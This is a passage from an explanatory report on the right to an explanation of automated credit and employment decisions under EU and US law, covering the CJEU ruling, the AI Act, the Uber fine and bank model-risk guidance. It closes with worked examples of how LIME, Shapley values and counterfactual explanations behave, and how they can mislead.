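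The Austrian court referred the matter to the CJEU, which first interpreted the word "meaningful". Its equivalents in other languages variously suggest that the information should be useful, relevant or important, and the Court decided that it should be all three. The Court then reasoned that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15 is to let people give their point of view and contest the result, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It also cited Recital 71, and concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it reached.

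This settled most of the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and her co-authors were correct that the recital creates no right by itself, but the Court used it to interpret a binding article. Their distinction between general and specific explanations also matters less now, because the Court requires elements of both.

The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, as it is under Regulation B in the United States. The Court also held that a model's complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular that it later withdrew, whereas the Court's judgment is binding.

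The Court held that providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also quoted European regulators' guidelines, under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

Instead, the Court of Justice suggested that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly because people can understand them without knowing how the model works internally. For the applicant who scored 380, one might read: "You would have got the loan with an income of 40,000, with six years in your job, or with no missed payments."

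Unlike some of the notices American law allows, this one mentions the missed payment. It also indirectly reveals how the model weighs income against time in the job. If another 10,000 of income or another four years in the job would each have been just enough, a year in the job counts as much as 2,500 of income. A lender that wanted to keep its weights secret might prefer to give rounder numbers.

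Companies would be taking a risk if they treated the suggestion as a guarantee. The Court said only that a national court "could" find such information sufficient, for one kind of profiling. The applicant learns a good deal about the result from the three alternatives, but less about the procedure, and nothing about why a missed payment should count so heavily. Whether software can produce reliable counterfactuals for complicated models is a separate question.

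The judgment also gives CK little means of checking whether an explanation is true, although the Austrian court had asked whether the information must let her do so. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that the company must explain any difference between the "actual" assessment and the one with equal weights. Neither measure would let her confirm that the company had described its procedure honestly. The legal scholar Metikoš (2025) called the outcome a "Pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. That seems too harsh if an independent body can inspect the model for them, which depends on how the Court dealt with trade secrets.

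### Who weighs the trade secrets

A company that believes a full explanation would reveal its trade secrets or other people's data cannot simply refuse to explain. According to the CJEU, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied people access if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot decide the outcome in advance when an authority or court must weigh each case.

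In the Loomis and SyRI cases, not even the judges could see how the models worked. The European approach lets someone independent examine a model while the company keeps it secret from competitors.

The judgment's weakness is that it relies on authorities having enough time and technical staff. Read literally, it requires companies to hand over the disputed information whenever they claim secrecy, but authorities will presumably see most of these cases only after someone complains, and many people don't know they can. PPC Land mentions a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

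In April, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. The authority planned to issue the final guidance later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a CPDP conference announcement.

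### Two newer rights

The GDPR's right to an explanation leaves out many decisions in which a person takes a real part. As under California's rules, a lender probably owes no explanation of the logic if a loan officer weighs the score and could approve the loan despite it. But Article 15 requires the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, and Metikoš notes that a broader reading is possible. Two newer laws address this gap more directly: Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

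| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A check of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
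| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied, and how they led to the result | How the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role the system played and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | Whoever made the decision, including a credit bureau if a lender draws strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer |
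| What else the person can do | Ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, under Article 22 | Give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision | Article 86 itself adds no right to a review |

The credit directive's right to an explanation is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a lender whose staff make every decision still owes an explanation if a computer helped to assess the applicant. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, borrowers get their rights from the national laws that implement it, and these may differ in detail.

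The directive places the duty to explain on the lender, while the SCHUFA ruling can place it on the bureau, so an applicant with a bad bureau score may be able to ask both for an explanation. A lender that buys scores will need enough information from the bureau to answer, much as employers in Colorado may need reasons from their software vendors.

Article 86 covers more kinds of decisions, including many in hiring, education, public benefits and insurance, but it is vaguer about what people can learn. Suppose an employer uses software to rank applicants and a manager picks ten to interview. The employer might tell a rejected applicant that the ranking was one of several things the manager considered. That describes the system's role but not why it ranked the applicant low. The applicant could reply that the low ranking was one of the "main elements" of the decision, so the explanation should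 include the reasons for it. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the right would add little to being told that the employer used AI.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that companies must disclose the logic and factors behind a decision, which it considers the minimum people need to detect mistakes and seek redress. BEUC also wants EU guidelines on how Article 86 fits with other laws, which would be useful because the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 will probably matter little for ordinary consumer loans, where the credit directive goes further, and more for jobs and benefits. Other parts of the AI Act require providers to inform deployers and authorities, whose needs differ from those of a rejected applicant.

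### What the delay does to Article 86

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for systems listed in Annex III of the act, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027.

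The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It does not change the wording or start date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

People probably cannot use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. One could reasonably argue from the wording that the right already applies, since the list exists and Article 86 refers to it directly, but this argument faces a further difficulty with older systems.

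Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from then on. A lender or employer that uses such a system today can therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, and it could keep arguing this after 2027 if the design stays the same.

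According to the amendment's recitals, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change. A hiring tool first sold in 2026 might still be exempt in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers and insurers have no final deadline.

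A lot will depend on what counts as a significant change. If a lender retrains the loan rule on newer borrowers and the penalty for a missed payment falls from 60 points to 55, the lender still has the same kind of rule, with different parameters. The lender would probably call this routine maintenance, but a refused applicant could point out that the new penalty changes who gets a loan.

### The Uber fine

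In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. France's data protection authority passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

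The Dutch authority found two separate violations. One was of Article 22, on automated decisions, because Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement. It blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare, and temporarily or in some cases permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, stresses that drivers could not earn anything through Uber while they were blocked, so the decisions affected them significantly.

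The finding under Article 13 was that Uber had not told drivers enough about this automated decision-making. Article 13 covers the information a company must give people in advance, not the explanations they can request after a decision. Drivers had already gone to court over such explanations, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had to explain some of its automated decisions to the drivers concerned.

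If Uber had clearly explained the rating, the threshold and the consequences to each driver, it would have avoided the finding under Article 13, but the blocking would still have been unlawful under Article 22 because a computer made the decision and no exception allowed it. Article 22 would not have applied if a manager had carefully reviewed every case.

PPC Land reports that the authority did not divide the fine between the two findings. The authority had fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, which suggests that most of the new fine is for the automated decisions, although the two cases may differ in other ways. PPC Land puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, so the fine is a little under half the maximum.

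Uber disputes the facts and the amount. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the company calling the fine "disproportionate". Uber maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also points out that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but this figure leaves out other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total.

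The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. It may not have to pay the full amount: PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled in court or were still being challenged.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also included the AI Act amendments. The proposal would replace the individual right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The conditions would still be contract, law and consent, but the proposal would clarify that an organisation can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

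Staff could in principle assess almost any loan application, so on a strict reading automation is almost never "necessary" and the contract exception covers very little. Under the proposal, a lender with 100,000 applications a year could rely on the exception without showing that it could not hire more staff. Businesses have supported the change for this reason. Applicants might also benefit from faster answers, and they would keep the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

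Opponents think the change would weaken people's main protection. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on solely automated decisions and make them easier. This is somewhat overstated, since the proposed article would still allow such decisions only under the listed conditions. But the concern about the contract exception is well founded. If companies no longer need to consider whether a person could decide, many will offer human review only on request, so people who don't know about the right won't get it.

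EU governments appear to share some of these doubts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, circulated on 20 February 2026, set out revisions to the Commission's GDPR proposals for national delegations to examine. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. The Council still has to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so the change could return.

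Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package in May 2026 and it became law in July, but PPC Land still described the future of Article 22 as unsettled in late August. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary broadly in favour of reform, doubts that the new wording would achieve much without changes to enforcement, because the authorities that have read the GDPR strictly would read the exemptions just as strictly.

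PPC Land suggests that under the proposed text, Uber could have argued more easily in its case that blocking a suspected fraudster was necessary for its contract with the driver, even though it could have asked an employee to check first. Uber would still have had to give drivers a way to reach a human and contest the decision. The finding that it had told drivers too little would probably not have changed.

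## Transparency owed to deployers and regulators

*Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that organisations that count as deployers under the AI Act cannot pass on information they never received. A lender that buys its scoring rule, for example, depends on the vendor for the reasons it gives applicants. In addition to the rights of people like the refused applicant, the AI Act therefore requires developers to give information to deployers and to the authorities that supervise them.

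The developer must meet these duties before anyone applies for a loan, so most of the information concerns the whole system rather than one person's case. The developer must also gather this information before documenting it, so the duties give it a legal reason to study its own model.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Three provisions matter most for high-risk systems such as credit scoring and hiring software. They will apply to these systems from December 2027, later than first planned.

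Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must let national authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that certify some systems) judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so authorities may not see the documentation unless they ask for it.

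According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. A description of how a provider made a model explains how the model works only when the model is simple. The vendor of the loan rule could cover most of these items in a few pages, and a reader would then know that a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points. If the vendor of a large neural network described its architecture, objective and data just as thoroughly, the reader would still not know why an applicant scored 380.

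Annex IV also requires providers to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" here probably means something closer to attributes such as income than to the numbers that training adjusts. Earlier EU laws on online platforms use "main parameters" for the criteria used to rank search results and recommendations, and no provider could go through the trained numbers in a large network one by one.

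*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and "where applicable" its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

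Article 14 requires human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter describes the most basic form of oversight as the ability to intervene or overrule. A loan officer who can approve an applicant despite a score of 380 has that ability, but has little basis for deciding when to use it without knowing what lowered the score.

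### Must the model itself be interpretable?

None of these provisions explicitly states whether a provider may sell a model that nobody can interpret. One argument that it may not is that Article 13 requires transparency in the system's design and covers the instructions separately, so good documentation alone should not be enough. Recital 72 supports this argument. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, the rule is meant to address concerns about "opacity and complexity" and to help deployers "to understand how the AI system works". On this reading, anyone selling a large network for credit scoring would have to make its workings understandable to lenders or switch to a simpler model.

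The other reading is that deployers need to interpret the output, which they can do without reading the model. A lender can interpret a score of 380 if it knows that, say, 15% of past borrowers with that score defaulted. The words "where applicable" suggest that a lawful system may have no ability to explain its outputs. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which would be odd to add if every model had to be readable. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques, including post hoc methods, as a way to meet Article 13.

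The second reading fits the text better, and Recital 72 is not binding. Under this reading, a provider may sell an opaque model but must give the people overseeing it some other way to catch its mistakes. A table of default rates isn't enough, because it shows a loan officer what a score of 380 usually means but not when the score is likely to be wrong, and under Article 14 the officer is supposed to notice such cases.

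How much transparency is "sufficient" remains unclear. Technical standards would normally settle this, and their absence was one reason for the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions scholars who want legislators to define "transparency" itself. Article 13 ties the appropriate amount to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, but a rejected applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which is in another chapter. A lender that needs reasons from its vendor to answer an applicant therefore cannot be sure that Article 13 entitles it to them. Recital 72 helps the lender's argument because it refers to deployers' obligations under the whole regulation, but it would be safer to write a right to those reasons into the contract.

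Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have thought about what overseers need in more detail than the legislators did. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, among others, discusses systems that hand control back to a human, as some automated cars do. The driver has to know why and what to do next, but does not need the model's internal logic, which could be a distraction when there is little time. A doctor reviewing a computer's diagnosis has to know why the system chose it over the alternatives. After an accident, investigators have to find the root cause and work out in what other circumstances the same failure could occur. "Appropriate and proportionate" could reasonably mean something different in each case.

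### The principles behind the Act

The Act's wording grew out of earlier, non-binding documents. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI that includes a principle of transparency and explainability. Its current version calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". Governments that support the recommendation make a political commitment, but companies have no legal obligation to follow it.

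In its guidelines of the same year, the European Commission's expert group made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and explainability part of transparency. The group wanted explanations suited to the recipient's expertise, whether that person was a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. It accepted that explaining a particular output is not always possible, and suggested that such cases might need traceability, audits and openness about the system's capabilities instead. Delseny and colleagues thought in 2021 that it was too early to know how complete an explanation such policies would require.

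The guidelines are still voluntary, though a recital of the AI Act refers to them. Articles 11, 13 and 14 will be binding, with fines for breaking them. The legislators kept the idea that different readers need different information, but did not turn the principle into a ban on models that people cannot explain. This history is another reason to prefer the second reading of Article 13.

### Rating explanation methods against the Act

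A provider that is allowed to use an opaque model needs to know which explanation methods would help it comply. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten post hoc methods that work with any kind of model. They first worked out what each provision requires of an explanation's faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A faithful explanation leaves out irrelevant factors, includes the relevant ones and covers the model's full rationale. Robustness means that similar cases get similar explanations and that the explanations are hard to manipulate. Complexity matters because some readers need a short explanation and others a detailed one.

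They then scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property, gave less weight to properties that a provision only partly requires, and averaged the results on a scale with a maximum of 1. They also excluded methods with the wrong scope. LIME, for example, explains single outputs, so they did not consider it for documenting the whole model.

| | Documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Deployers and overseers (Articles 13 and 14) | Person affected (Article 86) |
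|---|---|---|---|
| What to explain | The whole model | The whole model and single outputs | A single output |
| Full rationale | Required | Required to a reasonable degree | Not required |
| Length | Detailed | No requirement | Short |
| Best overall scores | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, came first for all three. RuleSHAP uses SHAP's results to build a set of if-then rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average output changes as one attribute varies, and Anchors looks for a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same output. LIME did badly, with marks that work out to 0.30 for Articles 13 and 14, where the lowest possible score is 0.20. Methods that search for counterfactuals got the lowest mark for stability because repeated runs can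 give different answers.

The scores are less precise than they look. ChatGPT produced the first set of marks, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature, without running the methods on any model. The rankings held up when the researchers made small changes to the legal weights, but the marks themselves are less certain. SHAP's 0.76 for documentation averages 0.87 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for detail. If its mark for detail were 2 instead of 3, its score would fall to 0.69, behind both RuleSHAP and PDP.

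Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing methods. SHAP's lead therefore does not show that it is faithful enough for any of these provisions. Its top faithfulness scores also assume exact Shapley values, and the faster approximations can be less faithful. The ranking leaves out interpretable models used to make the decisions, so a provider cannot use it to judge whether selling one would be better.

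### Model risk in banking

Long before the AI Act, bank supervisors worried about models that nobody understood, mainly because a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7 set out how banks should manage this "model risk". Under this guidance, documentation should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

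On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and two other bank regulators issued the same text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The documentation section now states only that adequate records help a bank manage its models, and no longer calls for records that a reader unfamiliar with a model could understand.

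The guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. For the loan rule, they would ask whether 60 points is a sensible penalty for a missed payment, compare the scores with actual defaults, and keep checking as the economy changes. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance says that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore compare its neural network with a logistic regression without looking inside the network. That comparison might miss a serious fault, since two models trained on the same flawed records can easily share it.

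The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, which the 2011 letter did not expressly exclude, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. Excluding simple arithmetic is reasonable because it is easy to understand. But generative AI and AI agents are among the hardest tools to understand, and banks have to work out suitable controls for them on their own.

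Banks that buy models from vendors may not receive the code or data. Under the guidance, sound practice still includes understanding a vendor's model, including its design and the data behind it. American lenders also need this understanding to meet their legal duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

Canada is moving in the other direction. Its banking supervisor, OSFI, issued *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. According to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), it covers all models used by federally regulated financial institutions, including third-party models. Companies had asked for more guidance on explainability, and according to a letter about the guideline, the final version adds it for every stage of a model's life. How much an institution has to do depends on its size, complexity and risks. OSFI's *Backgrounder*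 states that the guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach, so Canadian banks may use opaque models too. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI will supervise institutions against it.

### General-purpose and frontier models

Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the makers of these models must give authorities technical documentation on request. They must give companies that build the models into products enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. They must also publish a summary of the training content.

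Prighter's *Annex XI* page lists what the documentation for authorities must include, such as the training methods, data, computing power and energy use. One item is the "number of parameters", which plainly means the numbers inside the network, and another repeats the phrase about their "relevance", adding "as applicable". Makers of models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones, must also include their evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of their adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The list doesn't require makers to explain how a model arrives at a particular answer, and it is still a research question how far anyone could do so from its parameters.

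A company that builds hiring software on someone else's language model could have trouble explaining its rankings. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must let employers interpret the rankings, but the explanation may depend on a network it did not train. The company can argue that the model's maker owes it the information it needs to comply. The maker can answer that Article 53 protects trade secrets, or that it does not know how the network works either. Makers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the parameters and some other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. Publishing the parameters at least lets outside researchers study the network.

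Some American states have passed laws to address a different danger, catastrophic risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework covers how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they use and how they protect the model's parameters from theft. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements from January 2027, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits of these developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

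California's SB 53 does not require developers to explain how a model reaches its outputs. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the Illinois law is similar, so they probably do not require an explanation either. This makes some sense because a developer can often test whether a model can help with a weapon without knowing how it produces the answer. Tests are less informative about what the model would do in situations that nobody thought to test, where an explanation of its workings would be more useful. A developer could commit to providing one. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised in its framework to examine a model's internal workings before each release would be legally required to do so.

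## Whether computed explanations are true and useful to the person affected

A lender can see the reasons for a refusal in the loan rule itself, but with a large network it has to compute them, usually with LIME, Shapley values or counterfactual explanations. These methods run invented applicants through the model and use its outputs to estimate what mattered for the real applicant, so nobody has to look inside the model. The loan rule is a good place to try them first, because anyone can check the results against the rule.

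### LIME

Take the applicant who scored 380, with an income of 30, two years in the job and one missed payment. LIME works in four steps:

1. Invent a few thousand similar applicants. One might have an income of 32, three years in the job and one missed payment.
2. Score each of them with the model. This one gets 398.
3. Give the invented applicants more weight the closer they are to the real one.
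4. Find the weighted sum of the attributes that best reproduces the scores.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The loan rule is already a weighted sum, so LIME recovers the same weights: 4 points per thousand of income, 10 per year in the job and −60 per missed payment.

LIME is less reliable for the network unit described earlier, which computes income − 20 × missed payments − 15 and outputs zero when the total is negative. For someone with one missed payment, the output is zero up to an income of 35 and then rises by one for every extra thousand. If LIME draws incomes between 26 and 34, it estimates that income has no effect. If it draws them evenly between 20 and 40 and weights them equally, it estimates an effect of about 0.16 per thousand, which is not the true effect at any income. An engineer chose the neighbourhood's width, and the applicant would probably never know about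 it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average for all applicants, 486, and fixes the attributes at this applicant's values one at a time. Fixing income at 30 lowers the average to 446, fixing the time in the job at two years lowers it to 416, and fixing the missed payments at one lowers it to 380. The software repeats this for every possible order of the attributes. The Shapley value of an attribute is the average size of its step. For attribute j out of d attributes, the formula is:

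φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of attributes other than j, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. The term v(S) is the average output when the attributes in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before j. With three attributes, this share is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains only one.

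In a weighted sum with independent attributes, the order makes no difference. Each Shapley value is just the parameter times the applicant's distance from the average:

- income: 4 × (30 − 40) = −40
- years in the job: 10 × (2 − 5) = −30
- missed payments: −60 × (1 − 0.4) = −36

They add up to −106, the gap between 380 and 486, and they match the shortfalls from the second method in the Regulation B commentary.

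People with low incomes may miss more payments, but SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, normally ignores such links between attributes. When it fixes income at 30, it fills in the other attributes from all applicants, including rich ones. A version that filled them in only from people who earn 30 would attribute some of the effect of missed payments to income. The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Thirty attributes have over a billion combinations to average over, so software often uses shortcuts or estimates.

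### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would get a different decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call the explanation "strong" if it describes the closest such case and "weak" if it describes just one that a search found. Practical software produces weak explanations because it searches by rules of thumb that cannot guarantee finding the closest case.

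Any one of three changes would get the refused applicant a loan: another 10,000 of income, another four years in the job, or no missed payment. Which change is closest depends on how the software compares income with years and missed payments. Software commonly divides each change by how much that attribute typically varies. If income typically varies by 15,000, time in the job by 4 years and missed payments by 0.7, the three distances are 0.67, 1 and 1.43, so a search for the closest single change returns income. An applicant who gets only this answer does not learn that the missed payment was decisive, and one of the lawful American methods leaves it out too. Huang and Grote note that even the assumption that such a distance can be sensibly defined is contentious.

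### When two attributes act together

Suppose the lender adds an extra penalty of 60 points for anyone who has both an income below 35 and a missed payment. The applicant's score falls from 380 to 320. A reference applicant with an income of 40, the same two years in the job and no missed payments scores 480. Starting from the reference applicant, the software changes income and missed payments one at a time, and it assigns all 60 points to whichever it changes second. Averaged over both orders, each gets 30 points.

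With the ordinary points included, the Shapley values are −70 for income and −90 for the missed payment. Without the missed payment, the score would be 440, because removing either half of the combination removes the whole extra penalty. But the applicant might conclude from the Shapley values that it would be 320 + 90 = 410, just short of the pass mark.

The Shapley values are correct. They divide a shared penalty fairly between its two causes, but many people would read them as predictions of what happens if one cause is removed. A counterfactual that names the missed payment gives the right prediction here but leaves out the role of the low income. An applicant therefore needs to know which question an explanation answers, and a bar chart of Shapley values doesn't make this obvious.

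### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose everyone in the lender's records with an income below 35 has also spent less than three years in their job, and everyone else has been in theirs longer. One model refuses people with incomes below 35, and another refuses people with less than three years in their job. The two models make the same decisions about everyone on record, but Shapley values attribute every refusal to income in the first model and to time in the job in the second.

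In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that give the same predictions differ in their explanations. The study used 24 datasets from 16 fields. For each pair of models, it ranked the attributes by their Shapley values and scored how well the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The score was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. Tree-based models mostly agreed with each other but often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in the first (38% of the attribution) and age in the second (42%).

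Thackshanaramana attributes this to the form of the models. In a weighted sum, the Shapley value for income depends only on income. In a tree, it can also depend on missed payments, as it did with the extra penalty. If such combinations matter in the real world, more training data will not remove the disagreement.

The study may somewhat overemphasize the type of model. When models of the same type learned from the same records, their rankings matched perfectly, which suggests that the study was comparing practically identical models. Models that give the same yes-or-no answer can also give quite different scores. But the main finding doesn't depend on either point.

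It also doesn't show that any of the explanations are false, since each can be true of its own model. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a European lender has to describe the procedure it applied, so it must explain the model it used, not another that would have made the same decision. The applicant should still be careful about drawing lessons from the explanation, because a reason such as "too little time in the job" may reflect the lender's choice of software as much as any pattern in who repays loans.

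Thackshanaramana cites work by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who found that LIME, SHAP and other explanation methods produced substantially different attributions for the same model, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences. A company can therefore try several methods and choose the result it likes best.

### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what a person can safely infer from a correct explanation. Their test starts with every model the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. The score of 380 rules out all models that would give this applicant a different score, and the explanation then rules out some more. The explanation is *informative* if it rules out at least one pattern of scores for other applicants that was still possible given the score alone.

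For example, suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum and learns from LIME that three of the parameters are 4, 10 and −60. The applicant can then use the score of 380 to work out that the remaining parameter is 300, and so knows the whole rule. If the lender might be using any smooth function, the applicant learns almost nothing from the same three numbers, because the score could rise by 4 points per thousand at an income of exactly 30 and start falling at 30.01.

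Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods. Shapley values are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the applicant knows a limit on the depth. Strong counterfactuals are informative because they guarantee that every case closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. Weak counterfactuals lack this guarantee and are uninformative for deep trees and for smooth functions. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help if the possible models are complicated enough.

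This test is demanding because it counts only what a person can conclude with certainty. Few lenders would use a model whose scores change erratically between incomes of 30 and 30.01. The test also doesn't count isolated points, although an applicant who learns that an income of exactly 40 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged, knows one useful fact for certain. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful clues for someone exploring data or looking for software bugs. Their results matter more for the refused applicant, who has no access to the model and cannot check whether it behaves sensibly. The results also suggest that a lender could remedy the problem by limiting the complexity of its model and telling applicants about the limit.

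### Choosing the explanation in advance

SHAP tests a model on combinations of attributes that no real applicant has, and a dishonest lender can exploit this.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are citizens who have all lived at their address for a long time, and half are foreigners who have all moved in recently. The lender's model takes 60 points off every foreigner's score. The average deduction is 30, so a foreign applicant is 30 points below average, and SHAP attributes all 30 to nationality. The lender then changes the model so that it takes 60 points off citizens who moved recently and nothing off foreigners who have lived at their address for a long time. Nobody in either group applies, so no applicant's score changes, but SHAP now attributes all 30 points to length of residence.

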